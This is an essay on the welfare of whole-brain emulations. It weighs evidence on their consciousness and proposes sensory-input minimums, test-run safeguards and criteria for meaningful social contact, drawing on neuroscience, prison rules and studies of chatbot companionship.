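A well-known reply is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes. If she ends up without consciousness, either it vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or it faded while she went on insisting that everything looked as vivid as before. Both possibilities seem very odd. But the thought experiment assumes that such parts are possible, and Seth could answer that only something alive can do everything a neuron does. It also involves physical parts in a working brain, whereas an emulation is a program running on a separate computer.

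Another reply is that an accurate emulation matches its original in more than behaviour. Unlike a chatbot trained on diaries, it would say it was lonely because its model of the brain went through the same steps as the original's brain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, makes the related argument that two beings deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way, and that there could be artificial beings that don't differ from us in any relevant way. Seth would presumably say that being alive is the relevant difference, so the argument doesn't settle the dispute. Still, it means that anyone who wants to treat an emulation worse than its original has to name the difference and defend it.

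Sandberg suggests building a human emulation and asking whether it feels conscious and is in pain. An accurate emulation of a talkative person would say yes whether or not it felt anything, because the original would have said yes, so the answer would be less useful than he hopes. Its statements about solitude would still help show whether it had reproduced the original's response to isolation.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) reports that Ned Block thinks nobody yet knows whether consciousness depends on computational roles, on the biology that carries them out, or on both. He adds that until this is settled, we can't properly assess the consciousness of AI systems or of simpler animals. Given this disagreement, it would be unreasonable to put the probability that an accurate emulation is conscious close to zero or one.

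### How strong the evidence has to be

One option is to wait for proof that isolation harms emulations, but nobody can prove that an emulation feels anything, and the only direct test of whether isolation harms one is to isolate it. Waiting would avoid unnecessary rules, though it is better suited to harms that people can observe and then repair.

Waiting is especially risky because an emulation depends so completely on its operator. Chomanski uses a definition under which someone is vulnerable if they need something to flourish and can get it from only one source, which is free to withhold it. This closely fits an emulation's situation. He compares emulations to very small children, except that their dependence may last for their whole existence, even if they have adult minds.

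At the other extreme, Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, as *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes. This would prevent the isolation of emulations by preventing conscious emulations altogether, but it would also prevent any good lives they might have had and much useful research.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a position between these two. He calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. He argues that people should take precautions for sentience candidates in proportion to the risk. The precautions should be enough to reduce the risk, no heavier than necessary, acceptable in principle and consistent with what we do about similar risks. Birch wants citizens' assemblies to judge which precautions are proportionate,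 an idea he discusses with 80,000 Hours.

In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) considers organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. He is sceptical that current organoids are candidates because they have no working brainstem, and people generally agree that a brain-dead human is not sentient. But he sees warning signs that later organoids could be. By the same reasoning, the Japanese mouse model that covers only the cortex is a weak candidate, whereas an accurate emulation of a whole mouse brain would be a strong one. Birch told IEEE Spectrum (*Worry About Sentient AI*) that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI.

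Birch's approach leaves people to judge what is proportionate. An expected-cost calculation makes that judgement more explicit by putting numbers on it. The numbers will be guesses, but the calculation shows which ones affect the decision.

### An example with illustrative figures

Suppose the laboratory with the epilepsy drug wants to run emulated mice for thirty subjective days each in darkness and silence. The alternative is a simulated cage with light, sound, smells and another mouse. All the figures here are illustrative:

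| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that an emulated mouse is sentient | 10% |
| Probability that the isolation harms it, if it is sentient | 30% |
| Subjective hours at stake | 720 per mouse |
| Cost of building the simulated cage | $2,000, once |
| Cost of running the cage | $20 per mouse |

The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.3 × 720, or 21.6 hours per mouse. With one mouse, the laboratory would spend $2,020 to prevent that harm, about $94 per hour. With fifty mice, it would spend $3,000 to prevent 1,080 hours, which is less than $3 per hour. If people are willing to pay $10 to spare a mouse an hour of misery, the laboratory should provide the cage for fifty mice but not for one. Fifty is the more realistic number because copying an emulation costs little.

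Several things could reverse the result for the fifty mice:

- The probability of sentience is below about 2.8%.
- The cage prevents less than about 28% of the harm, for example because the simulated companion is a poor substitute for a mouse.
- The added sensory noise makes the experiment more than $7,800 more expensive.
- The mice do something like sleep in the dark, so that the probability of harm is close to zero.

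For an emulated person, most people would presumably pay far more than $10 an hour, so even one emulation might justify the cost.

So far this supports weighing each case rather than adopting a binding rule. But suppose the laboratory, which would like clean data, puts the probability of sentience at 5% and the probability of harm at 15%. With those figures, which nobody could show to be wrong, the cost of preventing an hour of harm rises to about $11, and the laboratory leaves all fifty mice in the dark. Slight optimism about two unknown numbers can change the decision, and the people who choose the numbers benefit from that change. This is the best argument for having somebody else set the figures beforehand in a rule that the laboratory can't reopen for each experiment.

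### The case against rules that come too early

A rule for emulations could hurt live animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) introduces a talk in which Sandberg describes emulation as the logical endpoint of replacing animal experiments with computer models. If a required minimum of sensory input or social contact makes emulations too expensive or too noisy to use, laboratories may go back to live mice, which almost certainly can suffer. If an emulated mouse has a 10% chance of being sentient, and isolation is equally bad for any sentient mouse, isolating one live mouse does about as much expected harm as isolating ten emulated ones. A rule that protected ten emulated mice but caused a laboratory to isolate two more live ones would therefore do more expected harm than good.

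This objection is stronger for mature emulations than for early ones. In the talk that Gizmodo describes, Sandberg pointed out that researchers will probably need to test live animals to make the emulations accurate. Early emulations may therefore add to animal research before they replace any of it. An operator who wants an exemption on these grounds should have to show which animal experiments the emulation replaces.

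Rules could also slow research on emulations that are unlikely to feel anything. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, expects virtual insects to help with neuroscience, robotics and artificial intelligence, and notes that fruit flies already serve as models for Alzheimer's disease and intellectual disability. With a virtual insect, researchers could switch single neurons, or parts of them, on and off to see what they do. A broad sensory minimum might forbid many of these experiments. It would also apply to hobbyists. Webb links to a collection of hundreds of demonstrations built on the fly connectome, including a simulated fly on a computer desktop.

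An early rule may also be hard to correct. The 15-day limit for prisoners started as an admittedly arbitrary choice, but three years later its author was calling it scientific. A rule that isn't enforced can also reassure people without protecting anyone. Chomanski cites scholars who think enforcement of the US Animal Welfare Act is weak. He also warns that an outright ban on emulations could create a black market run by unscrupulous people. He would prefer agencies to compete for emulations' business by protecting them, but he accepts that this won't work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts.

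These are good reasons not to impose a binding minimum on today's fly models, but much weaker reasons not to write a rule now that takes effect only when an emulation meets a stated condition. A sensible condition would be that the model covers the whole brain, including the brainstem, of a species that isolation harms, and that it responds to disturbance much as the original does. No existing model is close to meeting this condition, so the rule would not yet burden researchers.

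The condition should be looser for human emulations. The first ones may be inaccurate and unable to describe what is wrong with them, and providing some input and company will cost little compared with scanning and running a human brain. The minimum should therefore apply from the first run, unless the operator can show that the model lacks what it would need to suffer.

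## Setting a sensory minimum for full runs, tests and debugging sessions

A sensory minimum has to cover test runs and debugging as well as finished experiments, because many low-input states will probably be unplanned. The brain and its virtual world are likely to be separate programs, as they are in Eon's fly, so the brain can go on running when the world has stopped or doesn't exist yet. If a laboratory plans to keep emulated mice in darkness for thirty subjective days, somebody can object to the plan, but nobody can object beforehand to a state that nobody planned.

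### How an emulation could lose its input by accident

There are at least six ways this could happen:

- The brain runs before it has a body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two tests of a brain model. Researchers compare its activity with recordings from the animal, and they connect it to a virtual or robotic body. Embodiment is not yet standard practice, so many models may only ever get the first test.
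- The builders haven't modelled a sense yet, which is true of most of the senses of Eon's fly.
- Researchers test one region alone. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation needs a whole body or only a region such as the cortex or cerebellum.
- The virtual world crashes and the brain keeps running. Depending on the code, the sensory neurons may then get nothing, or they may get the last values over and over, like a frozen picture with one unending tone.
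- The emulation has finished one task and is waiting for the next.
- Researchers try many settings on many copies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, usually ran each experiment 30 times for one simulated second. They also repeated 164 experiments with the strength of every synapse 30% lower and 30% higher. At 30 runs each, that makes 14,760 seconds, or about four hours of simulated brain time.

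People will have reasons to do the same with human emulations. Linssen and Koene suggest checking an emulation against versions with different time steps or numerical precision, and each version would be a copy of a person. They also see a case for running the first tests right after the upload, when nobody has had much time to check the sensory connections.

A paused emulation doesn't need any input, because its simulated time has stopped. In a low-input state, simulated time keeps passing, even if the program runs slowly. The program that Shiu and colleagues used, for example, takes about five minutes to compute one simulated second. An operator who stops only the virtual world between tasks, perhaps to save money, cuts off the emulation's senses while it is still running.

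### What a brain model does without input

Shiu's fly model falls silent. Each neuron has a voltage *v*, which follows the equation

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T*

where *g* is the drive from other neurons, *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and *T* is 20 milliseconds. The neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts. Without any drive, *v* returns to −52 and stays there. If the whole model starts at rest and nobody stimulates it, it never produces a single spike. Activity that is already under way could perhaps circulate for a while through loops of neurons that excite each other, but nothing would restart it once it died out.

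Few of the model's neurons fire even when it has input. When Shiu and colleagues made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded. At 200 times a second, 455 did, which is less than 0.4%.

This silence is a simplifying assumption, not a finding about flies. Shiu and colleagues say it makes some predictions wrong, because inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing has no effect. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes an earlier fly model, with 20,089 neurons, that its builders used to simulate the brain's resting state. Whether a fly model is active without sensory input therefore depends partly on what its builders wanted to study.

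Living brains can become more active when they lose input. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that aren't there, sometimes detailed scenes with people in elaborate costumes, although they have no psychiatric illness. *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a 2026 review, explains that when the visual cortex is deprived of input, its neurons fire more often on their own and its synapses change how strongly they pass signals on. The usual explanation is that a neuron receiving less input than usual becomes more excitable until its firing rate is back to normal, and it may overshoot.

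In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) built this self-regulating mechanism into an artificial neural network that had learned to generate simple images. The mechanism kept the network working when its input was poor, but when the researchers removed the visual input, the network overcompensated and produced images of its own. The network was far simpler than a visual cortex, so the result shows only that the mechanism could cause hallucinations. In real neurons, the adjustment takes hours to days.

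A direct test of the explanation was less encouraging. In *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025) compared people with eye disease who hallucinated with people who had similar eyesight but didn't hallucinate. They applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head and recorded the weakest pulse that made each person see a flash. A more excitable cortex should need a weaker pulse. The median weakest pulse was 73% of the machine's maximum in 14 people who hallucinated and 78% in 15 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.162).

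However, both groups had lost sight, so the comparison tests why only some people with poor sight hallucinate. It can't rule out that lost input makes everyone's cortex more excitable. daSilva Morgan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sighted people saw flashes from weaker pulses after a short period without vision. Most people with failing sight don't get the syndrome. *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain* puts its prevalence among people with macular degeneration, a common eye disease, at 7.2% to 31.6%, depending on the type of clinic.

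An emulation could therefore become more active when it loses input, but only if its builders included the self-regulation. Shiu's model can't do this because its connection strengths are fixed. In an emulation that can, a few subjective minutes without input are probably too short to trigger the change, but a few subjective days may be long enough. Hallucinations are not necessarily unpleasant, and people with the syndrome generally realise that what they see isn't real, though an emulated mouse presumably couldn't work that out.

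### Disconnected cortex that seems to sleep

Some evidence also suggests that brain tissue without input may be fairly safe from suffering. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with hemispherotomy, which completely disconnects the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the disconnected part in the skull with its blood supply. It can't receive sensory signals, except sometimes from the nose, and it can't control the body, so it couldn't report any experiences it had.

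Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed scalp recordings from ten such children, taken while they were awake, before the operation and between 6 and 36 months after it. They measured how steeply the strength of the electrical activity falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. It falls more steeply in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. After the operation, the fall became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, reaching values between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep. Slow waves, at fewer than two per second, dominated the recordings from that side, while activity in the other hemisphere looked like that of an awake brain.

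Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the disconnected cortex has little or no awareness. Their caution seems right, because people sometimes dream in deep sleep, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite large slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region that is awake. The state was also not quite normal sleep. The waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleepers, and there were no spindles, which are brief bursts of faster activity. The diseased cortex's activity was already somewhat slow before the operation, although it became much slower afterwards.

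Colombo and colleagues attribute the slowing mainly to the loss of signals from below the cortex, including those from the brainstem that keep the cortex awake. Their reason is that the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the disconnected one but didn't slow down significantly. A whole-brain emulation with no senses connected would still have its brainstem, so it would be more like a person lying awake in a dark room than like the children's disconnected cortex. The study therefore gives little reassurance about such an emulation.

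The study is more reassuring about tests of a single cortical region, particularly a small one. In animal experiments, small isolated pieces of cortex are silent for long periods, while larger pieces produce continuous slow waves. But modellers often feed a cortical model steady random activity to keep it active, which might substitute for the missing brainstem input and wake the model up. A rule could therefore exempt single-region tests from the minimum as long as the operator checks that the region's activity looks like deep sleep.

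### Four properties to measure

A sensory minimum needs a baseline, and the natural one is the input the same emulation would receive during an ordinary waking day with a virtual body in a reasonably rich world. If the original person was blind, that baseline includes no light, so the minimum doesn't require any.

The McGill findings on unpatterned input show that requiring a minimum amount of input is not enough, so the table adds three other properties. The minimums are conventions chosen to be easy to check, because nobody has tested how far input can fall before it does harm.

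| Property | Measure | Illustrative floor |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Spikes per second in each sense's input neurons, averaged over a subjective minute | 50% of baseline in every sense |
| Variety over time | How much the average activity of groups of input neurons differs between ten-second periods, over a subjective hour | 50% of baseline, and no more than 200% |
| Dependence on the emulation's actions | How much better one can predict the next input by knowing what the brain has just told the body to do | 50% of baseline |
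| Power to change or end the input | Share of requests that change the input within ten subjective seconds | 100% |

An operator could meet the minimum with noise, which is how researchers usually stimulate the fly model. Shiu and colleagues, for example, made chosen neurons fire at random moments with a fixed average rate. The minimum applies to each sense separately because an operator might otherwise feed one sense heavily to make up for another. Somebody other than the operator should specify the baseline world, since an operator might be tempted to measure the baseline in a bare virtual room. A sense that the builders haven't modelled should count as zero, so that the operator can't simply leave it out. People can live well without a sense of smell, so a rule could allow that gap, but the operator should still have to record it.

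Comparing average input between periods is a better measure of variety than unpredictability, because random noise would get the highest possible score for unpredictability. If 1,000 input neurons each fire at random about 50 times a second, they produce roughly 500,000 spikes in ten seconds, and that total typically varies by only about 0.14% from one period to the next. Noise therefore scores close to zero, as does a frozen picture. A short film on a loop would still pass, so an inspector could also check how often the same sequence recurs over a subjective day. Switching between unrelated scenes would also score well, perhaps too well, which is the reason for the upper limit. The Pittsburgh subjects who preferred an intermediate amount of information suggest that more information isn't always better.

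Measuring how much the input depends on the emulation's actions takes two predictions. Suppose a program predicts the next second of input from earlier input alone, with an average error of 10 units. When it also uses the signals leaving the brain, the error falls to 6, a 40% improvement. If the improvement is 50% in the baseline world, the emulation scores 80%. If the input were a recorded film, the signals leaving the brain wouldn't improve the prediction, and the score would be zero.

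An operator could get a good score with a meaningless connection, such as a light that flickers whenever the emulation moves a finger. The software between brain and body may also control most of the body's movement. According to The Transmitter, the worm brain that walked a fly's body relied on an artificial network that researchers had trained to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Some of the fly demonstrations that Mineault examined have the same problem.

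One way to check whether an emulation controls its virtual body is to scramble the brain's connections. If the body walks just as well afterward, the emulation isn't controlling it. Shiu and colleagues tested their fly brain model by scrambling it. With the correct connections, stimulating the sugar neurons always activated the neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. Operators should not put a less accurate but still conscious copy through this test. They should use a version too crude to be a candidate for sentience, or run only the body and its controllers with shuffled recordings of the brain's output.

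The fourth property covers the exit as well as small changes, such as looking away or turning down a sound. Eon Systems' fly is an example of how it can fail. The company explains that its brain model activates neurons involved in escape when a dark shape approaches, but the virtual body can't flee yet. A more accurate emulation with this defect could be frightened by something it couldn't avoid.

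An inspector can test the exit by triggering requests at random times at the point where the emulation's signals leave the brain. An operator could cheat with an exit that works but leads to another empty room, so the new surroundings have to pass the other three measures. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the emulation knows how to make a request, so the log should include its real requests, and someone should investigate if there are none.

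### A procedure for test runs

An emulation in a test run is more likely to lose its input than one in a finished experiment, and its operators will be paying attention to something else. The following steps would prevent most accidents:

1. Connect the input before starting the brain. Run the virtual world with a simple stand-in, such as a network that just records what it receives, and fix as many faults as possible at this stage. Nobody can suffer from a bug in a recording program.
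2. Start the emulation in a state like deep sleep or anaesthesia, and wake it only after the input has passed the checks. The measure that Colombo and colleagues used could help to confirm that it is asleep.
3. Make the brain wait for the world. Eon's fly already alternates between brain and body in short steps. If the brain may not compute its next step until new sensory data arrive, a crashed world pauses the emulation automatically.
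4. Pause as well if the data from the world haven't changed at all for two subjective seconds, since a frozen world may go on sending the same picture. The program has to check this before it converts the picture into spikes, because random firing would make identical pictures look different.
5. Pause as soon as a task ends, and do not resume after a fault until somebody has found the cause.
6. Log every low-input second, meaning every subjective second in which an awake emulation is below any of the floors. Record the total for all copies and the longest continuous stretch for any one of them. Restoring an emulation from a checkpoint or deleting it must not remove its entries.

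Starting in a sleep-like state is the least reliable step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that helps switch a brain between sleep and waking. An emulation may therefore have no proper sleep state to start in. Sleep also doesn't guarantee unconsciousness. Colombo and colleagues cite studies in which people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience only 22% to 50% of the time, although a recent survey found about 70% for the deepest stage. Starting in a sleep-like state reduces the risk during start-up but can't replace the other steps.

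Measuring resting activity doesn't require sensory deprivation, though developers may object that some tests need low input. Linssen and Koene, for example, want to compare an emulation's spontaneous activity with that of a real brain. The emulation could rest in a quiet virtual room for this test. The children in the hemispherotomy study lay on a bed or in a parent's arms while researchers recorded them, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. Three minutes of clean recording were enough to include a child in the study.

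### One debugging session in numbers

Suppose an emulated mouse walks in circles, and its developers suspect that one set of connections is too strong. They test five strengths, running 30 copies at each for ten subjective minutes per copy, for a total of 150 copies and 25 subjective hours. The speed factor is 10, so each copy finishes in one minute of wall-clock time.

Without the procedure, the brain starts first and the virtual world takes nine seconds to load, which is 90 subjective seconds for the mouse. In 12 copies the world freezes halfway through. Each finished copy keeps running without its world for 24 seconds, or four subjective minutes, until a script collects the results. At six in the evening an engineer starts one more copy to inspect it, closes the window that runs the world, and goes home, leaving the brain running without a world until at least eight the next morning.

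| Cause of low input | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| World loads late | 150 × 90 seconds = 3.75 hours | None |
| World freezes | 12 × 5 minutes = 1 hour | 12 × 2 seconds = 24 seconds |
| Finished copies wait | 150 × 4 minutes = 10 hours | None |
| Extra copy runs overnight | 14 × 10 = 140 hours | At most 2 seconds |
| Total subjective time | 154.75 hours | At most 26 seconds |

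The session was meant to take 25 subjective hours, all with sensory input. It accidentally produced more than six times that many hours of low input, 90% of them in a single forgotten copy. That copy spent almost six days in a row without its senses, longer than the Army's volunteers spent in their cubicles. Neurons take hours to days to adjust to lost input, so this is the only copy in which that adjustment is likely to have got very far.

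If the log recorded only the total, this session would look the same as one in which 1,547 copies each lost their input for six minutes. Recording only the longest stretch would leave out the 14.75 hours spread over the other copies. The procedure would have prevented nearly all of the longest stretch and nearly all of those 14.75 hours, and the developers could still have run every test they wanted.

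## Defining meaningful social contact for an emulated mind

An emulation may receive the minimum sensory input and still have nobody to talk to. The contact minimum needs a definition of contact that an operator can't meet with a recorded greeting. The Nelson Mandela Rules leave a similar problem for prisons, because they refer to meaningful human contact without defining "meaningful."

### What counts as contact in a prison

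The most detailed explanation of meaningful contact comes from a group of experts who met at the University of Essex in April 2016. According to Penal Reform International's *Essex paper 3* (2017), contact should be face to face, without a physical barrier, more than fleeting, and allow empathy and "genuine dialogue". A guard leaving a food tray at the door doesn't meet this standard, and neither do prisoners shouting to each other through the vents. Relatives, friends, other prisoners, and guards who stop for a proper conversation can all provide meaningful contact, but it mustn't be limited to prison routines, criminal investigations and medical care.

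The Essex guidance isn't binding. The group based it on the purpose of Rule 44 and on human rights documents, not on experiments comparing kinds of contact. Others have still adopted it, including Shalev (2024), who collected 57 reports on prison systems around the world for *Mapping Solitary Confinement*. Some isolation units in her survey allow daily phone calls, while others forbid even newspapers and calendars. Under the Essex definition, a prisoner who phones his family every day but never talks to anyone in person is still in solitary confinement.

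Méndez describes the occasional contacts of isolated prisoners as "seldom freely chosen", closely following the Istanbul Statement. A daily visit from somebody the prisoner dislikes may be direct and long enough, but the prisoner might prefer to be alone.

Taken literally, the Essex definition would rule out all contact for emulations, because software always mediates their contact with others. A more sensible question is what direct contact allows people to do. People who meet in person can read each other's faces, interrupt and touch. Two emulations with virtual bodies in the same room could do all of this, and a human on a video call could do most of it.

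### Six criteria for contact

The prison definition and Méndez's remark suggest the first four criteria below. The last two are needed because an emulation is software.

- Responsiveness: the partner reacts to what the emulation says or does, and the emulation can affect the partner in return.
- Duration: the Essex group gives no number, but Rule 44 implies one, since a prisoner with more than two hours of meaningful contact a day isn't in solitary confinement. Two subjective hours a day could be a starting point, but it would be as much a convention as the 22 hours.
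- Continuity: at least some partners come back and remember earlier meetings. An operator could break this by restoring a partner from an old checkpoint, so that it greets a friend as a stranger.
- Freedom to start and end: the emulation can ask for company, refuse it and choose between partners.
- Privacy: the operator doesn't listen in. Otherwise the emulation can't safely complain about the operator to a friend.
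- Matched speed: both sides experience time at a similar enough rate to hold a conversation.

An automated check on whether the emulation is all right shouldn't count as meaningful contact, just as delivering a food tray to a prisoner in solitary confinement doesn't. A technician's questions to test its memory shouldn't count either, however friendly the technician is. Inspectors can check most of the criteria without breaching privacy if the log records who met, for how long and who ended the meeting, but not what they said.

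### Remote contact with people

In an isolation experiment by Tomova and colleagues (2020), people began to miss company within ten hours. The 40 volunteers, all sociable adults, had no email, social media or fiction, and 36 of them felt lonelier afterwards. On average, they rated their craving for company at 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting. The ratings for company varied more from person to person.

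The brain scans are weaker evidence than the comparison with hunger suggests. The researchers first examined a part of the midbrain chosen by its anatomy. Pictures of people socialising did not produce a significantly stronger response there after isolation than after fasting. They did produce one in a second region, chosen because it had responded to novelty and reward in another task. However, the response after isolation was not significantly stronger than on an ordinary day in either region. The experiment is good evidence that most people feel lonely within a day, but it doesn't give inspectors a brain measurement for detecting loneliness.

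Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, tested whether remote contact helps. Forty adolescents each spent up to four hours alone in a room twice, once with their phones and laptops and once without. With their devices, they spent about half the time in contact with others, nearly always by text message. They became lonelier both times, but less so with the devices (an effect size of 0.63, compared with 1.04 without). Their positive mood fell equally in both sessions. They were also less bored when they had the devices, so some of the benefit may have come from entertainment.

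Only two of the adolescents made video calls, so the study can't show whether seeing a face helps more. A 2020 Cochrane review led by Chris Noone found three small trials of video calls for older people, with 201 nursing home residents in total. The calls made little or no difference to loneliness after three months, though the reviewers considered the evidence very uncertain. Prison research doesn't answer the question either. A well-known study of video visits in Minnesota, by Grant Duwe and Susan McNeeley, measured reoffending, which is a poor guide to loneliness.

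### Conversations with AI companions

A conversational AI would be the cheapest partner for an emulation, but experiments on people have had mixed results on how much such a partner helps. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, people's loneliness scores fell during a chatbot session by about 7.6 points, from an average of 36.6. This drop was measured right after the conversation and may not last.

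A longer trial at the University of British Columbia measured loneliness over two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students gave Sam less support than they gave those partners. Li thinks this may explain why Sam didn't reduce loneliness, because people feel that they matter when they can help somebody. The trial didn't test that explanation directly.

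Other trials found no benefit or some harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French experiment with 12,365 adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, but she doesn't mention a control group.

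Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this correlation doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness.

Chatbot use probably does harm partly by displacing human contact, but an isolated emulation has none to displace. The French participants ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also warns that heavy chatbot use can have this effect. For an isolated emulation, an AI companion is probably better than silence, because it might at least improve the emulation's mood. But the UBC result is a good reason not to count those conversations as social contact. The students in that trial had plenty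 of other people around them, though, and its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions might do more for people who are more isolated.

### Comparing the possible partners

Duration, privacy and the freedom to start and end a meeting depend mostly on the operator's arrangements, whoever the partner is. The partners differ more on the other three criteria.

| Partner | Responsiveness | Continuity | Speed | Counts towards the minimum? |
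|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological human, by video | Good, but no touch | Good if the same person returns | Works only near human speed | Yes |
| Biological human, by text | Good, but no face or voice | Same as by video | Tolerates somewhat longer delays | Partly |
| Another emulation | Good if both are accurate | Good unless the operator resets one | Easy to match | Yes |
| Copy of the emulation | Good, but the copy has little news at first | Same as another emulation | Easy to match | Only after living apart |
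| Conversational AI | Good replies, but it may not benefit from care | Depends on its memory and updates | Limited by hardware | No, but useful as an extra |
| Scripted character | Only to what its writer foresaw | It always behaves the same way | Easy to match | No |
| Recording | None | It never changes | Easy to match | No |

Another emulation can count as company even if we aren't sure that programs can be conscious. If two emulations are equally accurate copies of human brains and the second feels nothing because it is a program, the first presumably feels nothing either and doesn't need company. This reasoning doesn't extend to a conversational AI, which doesn't reproduce a brain. There would be a case for counting such a system if researchers found good evidence that it could feel and benefit from friendship.

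### Contact that the emulation wrongly believes to be real

Suppose an emulated woman's sister stopped calling months ago, and the operator replaced her with a language model trained on the sister's messages. The woman talks to the model every evening, hasn't noticed the change, and says she isn't lonely. Do these conversations meet the contact minimum?

Imitated social contact might be enough for an emulated mind, because loneliness depends on how people perceive their relationships. If isolation does harm through the brain's response to seeming alone, the imitation may prevent that harm completely. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when told a message came from an AI. Telling an emulated mind that its contact is imitated may therefore take away some of the comfort.

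The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" supports the opposite answer. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, including that of having close friends, but Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to have friends and not just feel as if they did. The thought experiment isn't decisive, because when Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. Some of the resistance to plugging in may therefore be a preference for whatever life one already has.

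The practical objections don't depend on who is right about Nozick. The imitation may contradict a childhood memory that the sisters share, and if the woman discovers the deception, she will have reason to doubt everyone else she talks to. To prevent discovery, the operator would have to stop her from checking, which would isolate her further. A real sister could also notice that something was wrong and call a lawyer, which an imitation under the operator's control can't be relied on to do. And if the woman tries to help her sister, no one receives that help.

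Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist quoted by Osmonbekov, says a chatbot doesn't make people feel known and that "in the end, there's nothing there". Better memory might let a chatbot make people feel known, but Epley's second objection would still hold if the chatbot feels nothing.

So deceptive contact may well reduce suffering, but it shouldn't satisfy the minimum for an emulated person. The operator should have to tell the emulation what kind of partner it has. The woman could still choose to talk to an imitation of her sister, but the operator would have to find her other company as well. A false belief matters less if the partner is real. If she thinks a friend is a biological human and he is another emulation, the operator has misled her, but she isn't alone.

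### Whether a copy is company

An operator who has one emulation and nobody for it to talk to can make a copy in seconds. In one sense the copy is another mind, so the emulation wouldn't just be talking to itself. Once the two are running separately, each has its own experiences. One can be in pain while the other isn't, and neither knows what the other is thinking unless it asks. The philosopher Derek Parfit used imaginary cases in which one person divides into two to argue that the resulting people are distinct, even if each is closely connected to the original.

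A copy of an emulated mind may still be poor company for the original. At the moment of copying, both have the same memories, opinions and mood. If the program were deterministic and they received identical input in perfectly symmetrical rooms, they would say the same words at the same time. Any small difference would break the symmetry, but for a while they would have almost nothing to tell each other. If the original is miserable, the copy is too, and they may make each other feel worse. In 2002 Amanda Rose found that young people who dwelt on their problems together at length had closer friendships but more depression and anxiety.

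A copy of an emulated mind can still understand the original, care about it and be cared for in return. Similarity doesn't usually ruin company, as many close identical twins show, although twins have had separate lives since birth. Whether a copy counts as company therefore depends on whether company requires a different mind or just another one. Support probably doesn't require a different mind, but news, disagreement and correction do.

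A copy should count more as social contact as it diverges from the original. The operator could test this by privately asking each of them how the other would answer questions about recent events and current opinions. Once they predict each other no better than old friends usually can, the operator could treat the copy like any other emulation. This could take years if they share a room and much less time if they live apart.

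A copy made to keep an emulation company also needs social contact. An operator who puts the two in a room together meets a contact quota, but each mind has only one acquaintance. The rule should therefore require at least one regular partner who isn't a copy, require operators to get the emulation's agreement before copying it, and forbid them from deleting the copy when it is no longer needed as company.

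### Companions for emulated animals

Deception is less of a problem for an emulated mouse than for a person, because the mouse doesn't need to know whether its companion is conscious. The companion must provide the signals mice respond to and react appropriately. If a mouse's species, sex and age call for company, the safest choice is another emulated mouse, provided that both can smell, hear ultrasonic calls and feel each other's fur and warmth.

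A simulated mouse with the right smells, calls and touch probably can't suffer if it contains no model of a brain. This is an advantage over a second emulated mouse, which would double the number of animals at risk.

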